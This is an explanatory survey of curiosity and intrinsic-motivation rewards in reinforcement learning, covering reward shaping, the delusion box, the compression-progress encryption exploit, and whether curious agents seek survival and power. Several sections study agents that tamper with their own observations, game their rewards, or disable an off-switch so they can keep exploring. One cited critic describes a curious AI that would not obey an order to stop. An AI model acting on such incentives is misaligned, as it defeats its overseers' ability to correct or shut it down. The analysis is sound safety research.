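Information gain shows how much the exact form matters. Let the potential be minus the agent's uncertainty in bits. Without discounting, the potential-based bonus is simply the fall in uncertainty, which is information gain. With discounting, the two differ. Take the earlier trick coin, whose first flip yields 1 bit, and suppose that the result is useless to the agent. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the possible returns are:

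| Behaviour | Plain information gain | Potential-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the coin at once | 1 | 1 |
| Never flip it | 0 | 0.05 per step, worth 1 in total |

The plain version gives the agent an incentive to learn the result of the coin flip. The potential-based version rewards remaining ignorant just enough to cancel that incentive, so the agent flips the coin only if the result helps with something else.

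Lidayan and colleagues tested their theorem on a *meta-learner*, a program that trains another learning program. The task was a bandit problem with two slot-machine arms. One arm paid out 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and the learner had ten pulls to exploit the better one. Early in training, the learners switched arms too often, so the researchers chose a potential equal to the number of times the learner had pulled the first arm to pay out. With this potential, the meta-learner found good strategies sooner and still reached the best one. When the researchers used the same number directly as a reward, the learners stuck with the first arm to pay out even when it was the worse one.

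### Bonuses that stop mattering

Ordinary reinforcement learning usually aims for a good final policy rather than the best possible learning process. For this case, Lidayan and colleagues prove that if a potential over histories never falls during training and has an upper limit, then after enough training, any policy that maximises the combined reward comes within any chosen margin of the best score on the task.

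Within one episode, the rewards again cancel, and the only remaining term that the policy can affect is the potential at the end. Because this potential only rises and has a ceiling, it must eventually almost stop rising, after which a policy can gain very little by raising it further. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, and the proof assumes episodes of equal length.

In an experiment with 100 levers, one lever gave a reward of 10 and the rest gave nothing. The potential was the number of different levers tried so far. With a discount factor of 0.9, pulling a new lever always earned a bonus 0.9 higher than pulling an old one. Once the agent had tried them all, the bonus was −10 whichever lever it pulled, so it no longer affected the choice. Agents with this bonus tried more levers on average than agents without one, and they still learned to pull the right lever every time.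 Agents with a bonus for varied recent pulls kept switching between the right lever and the others, because switching kept earning them the bonus.

In *Mountain Car*, the car must first climb the opposite slope to gain enough speed to leave the valley. It loses 1 point per step until it gets out or the episode ends. Lidayan and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding distance from the valley floor, each over ten runs:

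| Bonus | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance, paid directly | Agents learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus |
| Current distance as a potential | The best policy was unchanged, but the bonus didn't help learning |
| Greatest distance so far as a potential | Agents learned to reach the goal sooner |

The second bonus probably failed because the car lost that reward whenever it rolled downhill, which it has to do to build up speed. The third bonus isn't reduced when the car temporarily retreats.

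They also rebuilt a prediction-error bonus for a small version of the noisy-television problem. One part was a potential based on how unfamiliar a state was to a fixed model. The other rewarded the dynamics model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions, which can't keep improving on pure noise. With a large enough weight, the original bonus reliably led agents to watch television and ignore the task. The rebuilt bonus helped them find the task reward sooner. However, the researchers had to choose the potentials by hand, and the environment had only eight states, which makes it much simpler than one with image observations.

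In 2024, Forbes and colleagues proposed a more automatic conversion, which pays the bonus as usual during an episode and subtracts the total, adjusted for discounting, at the last step. Lidayan and colleagues object that information doesn't lose its value when an episode ends. In 2025, Forbes and colleagues found that neither this conversion nor two related methods did better than plain RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a hard problem. A guarantee about the best policy is little use if the agent never learns enough to find that policy. Their new method, which adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would change which action is best for the task, did better than plain RND.

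### Which rewards fade?

A bonus can fade in two senses. It can shrink as a state becomes familiar, and its total over an endless run can have a limit. The table compares the rewards in both senses, and its last column shows which results are proved in a paper and which follow directly from the formula.

| Reward | Payment at a familiar place | Expected total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt{N}$ count bonus | Shrinks to zero | No limit | Formula; Viteri and colleagues prove the infinite total for the alarm |
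| Lifelong first-visit bonus, finite world | Zero after the first visit | Number of places | Formula |
| Episodic first-visit bonus | Returns every episode | No limit | Formula |
| Information gain | Shrinks to zero | Initial uncertainty, if finite | *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration* proves the shrinking, under assumptions; the limit follows from the formula |
| Prediction error at a noisy source | Levels off above zero | No limit | Formula; Viteri and colleagues prove that surprisal favours the noisy display at every discount factor below 1 |
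| Empowerment, calculated from the true state | Stays the same | No limit, if above zero | Formula; Viteri and colleagues prove a lasting average for the alarm |

Lidayan and colleagues list count-based bonuses among the natural examples for their theorem about bounded potentials. This holds for a count of the different states visited in a finite world, but not for the usual $1/\sqrt{N}$ bonus. The potential for that bonus would be its running total, which has no upper limit. At a single state, the total reaches about 199 after 10,000 visits and 2,000 after a million.

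The $1/\sqrt{N}$ bonus can still lose its influence simply because it shrinks with repeated visits. After 10,000 visits to every state, the bonus for any further visit is at most 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.95, all future bonuses together are then worth at most 0.2, which is too little to affect the choice between two policies unless they are almost equally good at the task. This argument requires a finite number of states and repeated visits to all of them. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a television with an endless supply of different channels would keep producing novelty bonuses.

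Fading also matters only relative to some other reward. If an agent has no extrinsic reward, halving all its bonuses makes no difference to what it should do. After 10,000 visits to the kitchen and 2,500 to the study, the next visit earns a bonus of about 0.01 in the kitchen and about 0.02 in the study. Both are tiny, but the study's bonus is still twice as large. Rescaling the bonuses during training, as VIME does, has a similar effect.

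A bonus that is sure to vanish can still take a long time to do so. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* derives a rate at which information gain shrinks, which depends on how smooth the world's dynamics are and how many inputs they have. At that rate, halving the bonus takes 16 times as much data for moderately smooth dynamics with two inputs, and 256 times as much with six.

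Morere and Ramos (2020) note in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* that a bonus for reaching a new area also persists in the agent's value estimates after the area has become familiar, so agents tend to explore too much and may move back and forth between neighbouring states. They instead learn separate values for the task and for exploration, and add them only when choosing an action. The designer can then switch exploration off at any time by giving the exploration values zero weight.

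Empowerment rewards don't fade unless the designer makes them fade. In the alarm environment, an agent that keeps the display earns an average of half a bit per step forever. A designer could reduce the reward's weight to zero during training, or use empowerment as a potential. Forbes and colleagues exclude most empowerment rewards from the guarantee for their 2024 conversion, because these rewards depend partly on future actions. But exact empowerment depends only on the actions the agent could take, not on those it later takes, so it is a fixed function of the state and can be used as a potential under the 1999 theorem.

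With a one-step horizon, the corridor has 1.58 bits of empowerment and each room has 1. If empowerment is used as a potential with no discounting, the agent gets 0.58 for stepping into the corridor and loses 0.58 for stepping out, which leaves the best policy for the task unchanged. If empowerment is used as a plain reward, the agent gets 1.58 for every step it stays in the corridor.

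## What would a perfect maximiser of these rewards do?

A perfect maximiser follows whichever policy scores highest, whatever its designer intended. If it behaves badly, the reward is at fault, not the training. Viteri and colleagues work out the best policies for about a dozen intrinsic rewards and ask how much an agent following them would find out. Their main example is the alarm machine from earlier sections.

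### The alarm machine

On its first move, the agent either inspects the machine or plays. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off the display for good. Playing keeps the display on but gives a random reading instead of the answer. The alarm rings at most once, and the agent can hear it either way.

After that, display readings alternate with alarm readings. The agent already knows that it picks the display's digit and that a coin toss decides the colour, so it has nothing to learn from the display.

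To compare the two choices, Viteri and colleagues ask whether one agent's record could stand in for another's. If an agent inspects, a program with access to its record could fabricate the record of an agent that played. The program would toss coins for the colours, fill in the digits the playing agent would have picked, and copy the alarm readings. In every possible world, the fabricated records would have the same probabilities as real ones.

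The reverse doesn't work, because the program would have to determine whether the alarm will ever ring. However long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later or never ring, so waiting longer doesn't help. Any rule the program uses will be wrong at least half the time in some possible world. Inspecting is therefore strictly better by this test. An agent that inspects with probability $s$ leaves an unavoidable error of $(1-s)/2$.

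This standard is demanding because the program must be accurate in every world, including very unlikely ones. In the paper's example for rewards that depend on beliefs, an alarm has a probability of 1/2 of never ringing, 1/4 of ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on. After ten silent readings, the chance that it will still ring is only 1 in 1,025, so the agent that played is almost certain of the answer, but it still fails the test.

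### Which rewards lead the agent to inspect?

The paper's formulas give the following totals, in bits, for a discount factor of 0.95. The empowerment figures leave out the starting position, which adds the same amount either way.

| Reward | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 2.8 | 13.3 |
| One-step empowerment | 0 | 9.7 |
| Information gain | 1.8 | 1.6 |

An agent rewarded for surprisal plays because every new colour earns it 1 bit. The first move makes no difference, since the inspection result and the random reading are equally surprising. A more patient agent prefers playing even more strongly. At a discount factor of 0.99, the colours that appear after the first move are worth about 50 bits.

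An agent rewarded for empowerment also plays, but it does so because it controls the digits. The result is the same however many actions ahead the calculation looks. The reward works as intended here, since empowerment is meant to measure control and the agent keeps more control by playing. But this means a perfect maximiser of empowerment may give up knowledge to keep an option that teaches it nothing.

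Count bonuses have a similar effect over a fixed run of 64 or more steps. After inspecting, the agent sees the same blank reading almost every time, so its bonus for that reading shrinks quickly. Playing spreads the visits over more kinds of reading. Over 1,000 steps, inspecting earns at most 65 and playing can earn at least 85.

Rewarding information gain leads the agent to inspect whenever the discount factor is below 1 or the run has a fixed number of steps. But if a designer removes the discount to make the agent perfectly patient, every policy earns the same 2 bits over an endless run, and the agent has no reason to inspect.

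Three other rewards do badly in small environments built for them. In one, the agent can read an unknown bit or move to a random state, and after that nothing more happens. The maximum occupancy principle, which rewards varied actions and unpredictable results, gives an agent that reads with probability $p$ a total of

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)+(1-p).$$

This is highest at $p = 1/3$, where it equals 1.58 bits. The score is zero if the agent always reads the bit. In the other two environments, a perfect maximiser of state entropy never reads the unknown bit, and a perfect maximiser of the DIAYN objective for distinct skills reads it at most half the time.

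### Learning less, but in more steps

Some rewards measure how much the agent's beliefs change. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) uses two of these. Let $q$ be the agent's probability for a possible world before an observation, and $p$ its probability afterwards. One reward adds up $|p-q|$ over all the worlds, and the other adds up $(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2$. With either reward, the agent inspects the alarm machine, even without discounting.

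They fail in the earlier choice between learning four unknown bits at once and learning three of them one at a time. Without discounting, the totals are:

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of squared changes in belief | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1.88 | 3 |
| Sum of squared changes in square roots | 1.50 | 1.76 |

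The absolute-change reward is at most 2 for a single update, however much the agent learns from it, so several small updates can give more total reward than one large one. Both movement rewards favour the three stages at any discount factor of 0.9 or higher.

### When information gain is enough

Viteri and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many possible worlds and each starts with nonzero probability, an agent's total undiscounted information gain is higher whenever its evidence is strictly better by the paper's test. If some policy collects everything that any other policy could reveal, the policies that maximise information gain are exactly the ones that do so. The same results hold for the sum of squared changes.

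The proof works because every world's probability is above some fixed minimum. If that minimum is 1 per cent, an average error of 0.01 per cent means the error in any one world is at most 1 per cent. The alarm machine has infinitely many worlds with ever smaller probabilities, so the average error can shrink to zero while the error in some very unlikely world stays at one half. The theorem also holds for some better-behaved infinite sets of worlds.

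The guarantee doesn't hold for discounted information gain. Suppose an agent must choose between learning one bit now and learning two bits two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.5, the single bit is worth 1 and the two later bits are worth 0.5 in total, so the agent chooses the single bit. Discounting restores the incentive to inspect in the alarm machine, but in other cases it can make an agent learn less than it could have.

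Sometimes no policy can learn everything. If an agent may read only one of two unknown bits, it will miss the other whatever the reward. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rises with every strict improvement in exploration, for any set of worlds, but they prove that no algorithm can calculate such a score in general. They tested simpler versions on 22 sets of four or eight worlds. One version did better than the sum of squared changes in 18 cases, worse in two and tied in two. An earlier benchmark, with a pass mark set in advance, had produced no wins, so there is little evidence yet that the score is useful in practice.

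Even an agent with a flawed reward may see plenty of informative things during training, on its way to a policy that ignores them.

### Agents that want only to know

The alarm machine is a single small environment, but an older line of theory concerns what a perfect maximiser would do in almost any world. It starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable world, gives simpler ones more weight and maximises an external reward. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) replaced that reward with the goal of exploring the world as well as possible.

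Researchers have since studied two main versions of this *knowledge-seeking agent*. The entropy-seeking agent looks for observations that are hard to predict under its current beliefs. The information-seeking agent looks for observations that it expects will reduce its uncertainty about which world it is in.

In a world without chance, the two goals are equivalent because all surprise is information. Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that each agent eventually does as well as possible by its own standard in every deterministic computable world.

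When outcomes are random, the entropy-seeking agent may keep flipping a fair coin, just as an agent rewarded for surprisal would. Orseau and colleagues prove that the information-seeking agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids traps it could never leave. It also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. Viteri and colleagues point out that this last guarantee covers only what the agent could still do from its present position, so an agent that has already given up its chance to read the fourth bit may never learn it.

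Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, built approximate versions of these agents that planned six steps ahead. They tested the agents in a 10-by-10 maze containing a dispenser that paid out with 75 per cent probability. In one set of runs, the agents were given the layout but not the dispenser's location. Once the entropy-seeking agents found the dispenser, they stayed there because its payouts were the only unpredictable thing left. The payouts did not count as rewards for these agents. The information-seeking agent had nothing more to learn and wandered at random.

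In other runs the agents also had to learn the layout, and the information-seeking agent explored considerably more than the others. In one example it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had explored more than 90 per cent of the maze by step 440. It then kept returning to familiar squares to refine its estimates.

No one could build the ideal agents. Leike and Hutter prove that a program could approximate a nearly optimal version of either one, meaning its answers would eventually settle on the right action. But there is no general way to tell when they have.

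### The delusion box

A perfect maximiser might also tamper with its own observations. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a *delusion box*, a device between an agent and the world that runs any program the agent chooses. The program can replace the agent's observations with anything.

Their reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward at every step. It doesn't need to be sure that the box exists. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent would otherwise average 0.5, they argue that it will use the box by the time it thinks the box is more than two-thirds likely to be real.

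Two other agents use it. An agent whose goal is to see certain observations writes those observations if that is quicker than achieving the goal in the world. An agent rewarded for correct predictions writes something easy to predict and blocks out everything else.

A knowledge-seeking agent has no such shortcut. It tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, and it learns nothing about the world behind the box from observations it wrote itself. It may learn that the box exists, but after that it learns more by observing the world directly. Ring and Orseau conclude that the ideal knowledge-seeking agent won't use the box consistently, though it could still try it. They argue most of this informally rather than proving it.

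Their argument also relies on the world being deterministic. The agent they describe seeks entropy, so if its box could draw on a real source of randomness, it would have a reason to fill its view with coin tosses. An information-seeking agent would have no such reason. Resisting the box is therefore separate from resisting noise, and only the information-seeking agent clearly does both.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But their argument shows only that such an agent stays interested in the real world, not what it would do there. An agent can also avoid the delusion box without being curious. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard favours calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. An agent that wants a warm house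 then gains nothing by faking the thermometer reading, because the house in its model is still cold. Hibbard accepts that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one has simpler problems. His example is that he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

### Compression progress and the encryption machine

Schmidhuber has made the most ambitious claims for any of these rewards. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), he proposes that data seem more beautiful to an observer who can compress them further, and more interesting while the observer's compression is improving. A tune whose pattern the listener already knows may be beautiful, but it is boring. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) extends the idea to science, art, music and jokes, all of which involve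 finding a regularity that the observer hadn't noticed.

At the Singularity Summit in 2009, Schmidhuber reportedly proposed compression progress as the best and most moral utility function for an AI. He expected it to motivate an AI to do science and make art. During the Q&A, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an AI could get more reward by building a machine that encrypts very regular data with a secret key and then reveals the key.

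Suppose the machine encrypts a billion zeros with a random 128-bit key. The output looks like noise, so the agent has to store all billion bits. When the machine reveals the key, the agent can replace the whole record with the key and a short program that regenerates it. The agent gets almost a billion bits of compression progress for discovering that the original data was all zeros. The machine then picks a new key and starts again. Science seems unlikely to give the agent as much reward.

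Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* defines curiosity as a desire for data with a regularity that the observer doesn't yet know. This definition doesn't obviously exclude the machine, because the encrypted zeros are perfectly regular and the agent can't detect this until it has the key.

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) discusses a similar example by Steve Rayhawk. A generator turns a hidden seed of $n$ bits into a sequence of $2^n$ bits that looks random. With a 40-bit seed, the sequence is about a trillion bits long, and finding the seed compresses it to little more than 40 bits.

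Looks shows that the trick depends on the agent's limited computing power. An agent that ignores computing time could compress the sequence before seeing the seed, by storing a program that tries every possible seed until one fits, so the seed would be worth nothing. If computing time counts, but only logarithmically, the seed is worth about $\log_2 n$ bits, or roughly 5 in this example. The problem largely remains, because Schmidhuber's principle is meant for agents that can't try every seed.

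Looks therefore suggests giving more weight to progress on some data, such as faces or the contents of books, and none to sequences like Rayhawk's. This would block the exploit, but the designer would have to decide in advance what is worth understanding. The principle was attractive largely because it seemed to make that unnecessary. His other caveat is about people, who tend to overvalue immediate rewards. He thinks they prefer experiences that stop them from using up the pleasure of discovery too quickly, even if they get less of it in total.

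Looks thanks both Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for discussions, but Schmidhuber doesn't seem to have published a reply to the objection.

Unlimited computing power wouldn't remove every problem. Viteri and colleagues describe an agent with two buttons. One reveals an unknown bit about the world, and the other gives the result of a coin toss. Every later observation repeats the first, so either button produces a row of zeros or a row of ones with equal probability. A compressor without information about how the buttons are wired can't distinguish a fact about the world from a coin toss. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any such compressor, even one that always finds the shortest description, there is a wiring in which pressing the coin-toss button is one of the best policies. Information gain, calculated with knowledge of the wiring, is 1 bit for the button that reveals the unknown bit and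 zero for the other.

### Does the objection reach information gain?

The encryption objection mostly doesn't apply to exact information gain. If the key was fixed from the start and is part of what the agent doesn't know about its world, learning it earns at most 128 bits of reward, however many zeros the machine encrypts. An ideal reasoner that knew how the machine worked could find the key by testing every possible key against the first few hundred bits of output, so it would learn nothing new when the key was announced. If the machine picks each new key by a chance process that the agent already understands, the keys are noise and earn no reward.

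What a perfect maximiser would do depends on what the designer counts as a fact about the world. Suppose the agent is rewarded for learning any hidden fact about its present surroundings, with no penalty for creating new uncertainty. It can shuffle a pack of cards, look through it and earn about 226 bits of reward, as often as it likes. If the designer subtracted the uncertainty that each shuffle creates, the total would be zero. It would also be zero if the designer rewarded only knowledge of how the world works, because the agent already understands shuffling.

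The protection is also weaker for agents that can't calculate their beliefs exactly. VIME, for example, rewards changes in a neural network's estimated weights, so an agent could keep earning rewards from data designed to keep changing those weights, even if the data contained little information about the world.

Even a reward for exact information gain doesn't depend on how important the facts are. If a library's contents are part of the unknown world, reading a book of random digits may earn the agent more reward than reading a physics textbook of the same length, because the agent can't predict any digit from the ones before it.

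## Does curiosity give an agent reasons to survive, gain control or protect people?

An agent learns nothing after it stops running, and it can't see what lies behind a door it can't open. An agent with only a curiosity reward may therefore have reasons to stay alive and gain control over its surroundings, although neither appears in the reward formula. Video games in which the character can die offer a simple way to test for survival behavior, by checking whether an agent that gets no reward for staying alive still learns to avoid death.

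### Why curious agents avoided dying

The large-scale study by Burda and colleagues, which included the television maze, mainly looked at what agents do without a task. It covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two-player *Pong*, two simulated-robot tasks and two mazes. The agents' only reward was prediction error.

Burda and colleagues also hid the end-of-episode signal from the learning algorithm, because it can reveal much of the task. In *Breakout*, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and longer games mean higher scores. An agent that earns 1 for every step it is alive and 0 for dying can play *Breakout* well without curiosity. Prediction errors are never negative, so with the signal in place a curiosity reward would partly reward staying alive. Without the signal, the agent's return continues into the next game, and dying is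 treated like any other transition.

Burda and colleagues recorded the game score but never gave it to the agents. Curious agents outscored a randomly moving agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games when they used inverse-model features, and in 70 per cent when they used features from a random network. Random play is easy to beat, but in some games the curious agents' scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. In others, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curiosity didn't help and could make an agent score worse than random play.

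The agents also learned to avoid dying. In *Breakout*, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the ball knocks more of them out, so a longer game keeps showing the agent things it can't yet predict. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restarts with the full wall of bricks, which the agent has seen many times, so dying earns it little curiosity reward.

Some agents became skilled at controlling their surroundings for the same reason. A curious agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of *Super Mario Bros.* reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In two-player *Pong*, one curious agent controlled both paddles and had an incentive to keep the ball in play rather than to win. The rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the Atari emulator.

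Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers tend to put new things where they want the player to go. This limits how far the results apply to environments that nobody designed.

### What depends on the reset

These agents sought survival as a means to novelty, and only because of what happened when they died. Suppose an agent deep into a game earns 1 per step from unfamiliar sights. After a restart, it earns nothing for 20 steps because it knows them by heart, and then earns 1 per step again. With a discount factor of 0.99, its prospects are:

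| What death leads to | Return after dying | Return from staying alive |
|---|---|---|
| The familiar start | 82 | 100 |
| Nothing, ever again | 0 | 100 |
| A newly generated level that earns 2 per step for 20 steps, then 1 | 118 | 100 |

In the last case the agent should die on purpose. Nothing about its curiosity has changed.

A task reward can create a similar incentive. In their paper on random network distillation (RND), Burda and colleagues note that if an agent's points also counted past "game over", it could collect an easy reward near the start, get itself killed and repeat this forever. They therefore let only the novelty return carry over into the next game.

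None of these agents faced permanent death. An agent couldn't learn to avoid it by trial and error, because the first death would end its learning. It would have to predict the loss using a model of the world. The games show that curiosity can make survival useful, but they don't test whether a curious agent would recognise a threat it had never encountered.

### Dancing with skulls

RND agents, which were rewarded for both novelty and game score, often seemed reckless. Burda and colleagues noticed that once the agents had collected all the points they knew how to get reliably, they often settled into playing with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Agents behaved similarly in *Pitfall!*, another Atari game.

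Burda and colleagues' tentative explanation is that dangerous states are hard to reach, so they make up less of the agent's past experience than safe ones, and the novelty bonus for them shrinks more slowly.

A recording of one episode fits this explanation. Burda and colleagues labelled 21 spikes in the novelty bonus as the agent made its way to a torch. Eight came when it narrowly escaped an enemy and four when it lost a life, so dying was itself fairly novel.

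The timing also makes sense, because the return from points ended at "game over" and an agent that died could lose the points it had yet to collect. After it had collected them, dying only meant having to walk back. This explanation is an inference from how the rewards worked, and the researchers saw the dancing while watching the agents play but did not measure it.

The same kind of incentive led to caution in *Breakout*, where the agent had to stay alive to see anything new, and to recklessness in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the rarest sights were right next to the things that could kill it.

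### Explorers that try everything

If there is no reset, thorough exploration can be fatal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a result about agents that maximise an external reward between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy is the discounted average of its future rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The main theorem has two assumptions:

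- **The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal.** In every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value possible from its current position shrinks to zero, with probability 1.
- **There is no heaven.** In the true environment, no course of action has a value that approaches 1, which would mean almost perfect rewards forever.

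The theorem then implies that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring forever and the same finite plan would each time have at least some fixed probability of causing the event. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

The argument depends mostly on the first assumption. Suppose there is a red button, and each press has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent. The agent has pressed it 99 times and survived. Suppose also that there is a second environment, identical to the real one until the hundredth press, after which every reward is perfect forever. If the agent never presses the button again, its experience will be the same in both environments, but in the second it will miss the perfect rewards. Its guarantee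 covers the second environment too, so it must press again. The same argument applies after 100 presses, or a million. The agent's chance of surviving 1,000 presses is about 0.004 per cent, and with endless presses it falls to zero.

The agent can avoid this fate only if the button and every opportunity like it disappear, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. A chess program is no less capable for being unable to destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it became unable to destroy itself.

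They also prove a slightly weaker version for agents that come close to the best value only on average over time. For these agents, either the event happens or the opportunities for it no longer take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out, but he thought it unlikely and never tried it, whereas the agents in the theorem would eventually have to try it.

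Despite the title, the theorem is about agents willing to test every possibility, not agents rewarded for curiosity. Two of the known agents it covers, BayesExp and Inq, explore by looking for information gain, but they do it to earn an external reward. A pure information-seeker has no external reward to be optimal for, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem is therefore consistent with Orseau and colleagues' result that the ideal information-seeking agent avoids traps it could never leave.

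The theorem need not apply to AIXI, the ideal reward-maximiser from the previous section, because AIXI may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 afterwards, but there is a 50% chance that the date will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth about 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, there is only about a 1 in 103 chance that the date will ever come. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying, which may be a mistake but keeps it intact.

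Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions, so the approach is only as safe as the mentor. Mentee asks for help more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor. They prove that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

### Time, instruments and access

The general argument that curiosity leads to power-seeking is that, whatever an agent wants to learn, it needs time, instruments and access to what it studies. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, to acquire equipment and computing power, and to get around restrictions on its access. The best-known theorems about power-seeking assume rewards based on states, so they don't settle where this argument holds and where it fails.

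Suppose an agent has one step left before someone switches it off. It can use that step to flip a coin, or to disable the switch and flip coins from then on. As before, the agent earns 1 bit of surprisal on every flip of a fair coin, and 1 bit of information gain on only the first flip of a trick coin.

| Agent | Discount factor | Flip a coin | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal, fair coin | 0.95 | 1 | 19 |
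| Surprisal, fair coin | 0.4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Information gain, nine unflipped trick coins | 0.95 | 1 | 7.0 |
| Information gain, no unflipped trick coins | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The argument holds in the first and third rows. It fails in the second because the agent gives too little weight to the future it would gain. In the last, the agent has nothing left to learn, so it has no preference about whether it runs, and even a slight reason from elsewhere would decide the matter.

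For an agent that seeks information, the expected value of surviving is at most the amount of uncertainty it has left to resolve. An agent studying the actual universe may have so much left that this limit makes no practical difference.

A curious agent also has a reason to want better tools even when there is a limited amount to learn. With a discount factor of 0.95, flipping nine trick coins one at a time is worth 7.4 bits. A machine that flips them all at once raises this to 9 bits, because the agent learns the same amount sooner.

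The argument is also weaker when an agent has an easy source of novelty nearby. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues also trained agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* with a prediction-error bonus in place of RND. These agents ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict which room it would be in a moment later. The doorway had the same effect as the television in the maze, although nobody had put it there for that purpose. The agents averaged 400 points, about a twentieth of the RND agents' score.

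An agent that has found such a doorway has little reason to look for keys or open new rooms, but it still has a strong reason to keep running, as the first row of the table shows. It will stay at the doorway only if it can't find or make a richer source of randomness. A surprisal maximiser that can build things, for example, might have reason to make a great many coins to flip.

The evidence on longer horizons is mixed. When Burda and colleagues trained RND agents on novelty alone, those with a discount factor of 0.999 explored more rooms than those with 0.99. (A reward 100 steps away keeps 90 per cent of its value at 0.999 and 37 per cent at 0.99.) But when they combined novelty with the game score, raising the novelty discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 made the agents perform worse. Even their best agents rarely learned to save keys for the end of the level, although that would have given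 them access to a new room, so a formula can reward a long-term plan before agents are good enough at planning to carry it out.

### Would a curious AI keep people around?

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity could make a very powerful AI safe for people. In a July 2023 online discussion about the aims of his new AI company, xAI, he said the safest approach is an AI that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He added that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together are probably less interesting than humanity. The approach also appealed to Musk because nobody would have to decide whose morality to program into the AI.

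He made the same argument to the biographer Walter Isaacson in October 2026. According to a Chinese translation of the interview, 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, he expects a curious AI to want to support people and see what they become. He also said that a superintelligence probably wouldn't care about us, and compared us to chimpanzees, which humans mostly leave alone in the jungle. It isn't obvious how an AI could be both fascinated by people and indifferent to them.

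The blogger Scott Alexander responds to the original proposal in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually come to harm as a result. He suggests that an AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group.

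Interest also fades. Alexander writes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, and went back to less pleasant experiments once they knew. Even while an AI still finds people interesting, leaving their society intact may be an inefficient way to study them. The AI could dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and simulate the rest. It could also replace people with something it finds more interesting, such as intelligent lizards.

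His other main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal. Developers could reward an AI for everything that looks curious and still end up with one that has a different goal. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system might explore jungles and icy moons during training, then destroy the solar system because an empty one is easy to know completely. He also notes that an AI trained to follow orders can be told to be curious and then told to stop, whereas an AI whose only goal is curiosity has no reason to obey an order to stop.

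In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Musk on one of these points, asking whether people, even if they are more interesting than rocks, are more interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk's answer is the best reply to the objections so far. He said that variety matters as well as quantity. He argued that getting rid of humanity would free up enough material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all much like the ones the AI already had, while the AI would lose all the information associated with humanity and never see how people might develop.

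This is a stronger argument than the comparison with rocks, because it concerns what the AI would gain and lose by keeping people. An AI with a galaxy to work with can have both people and intelligent lizards. Extinction is also permanent, so an agent that doesn't yet know what it will want to find out has a reason to preserve its sources of information.

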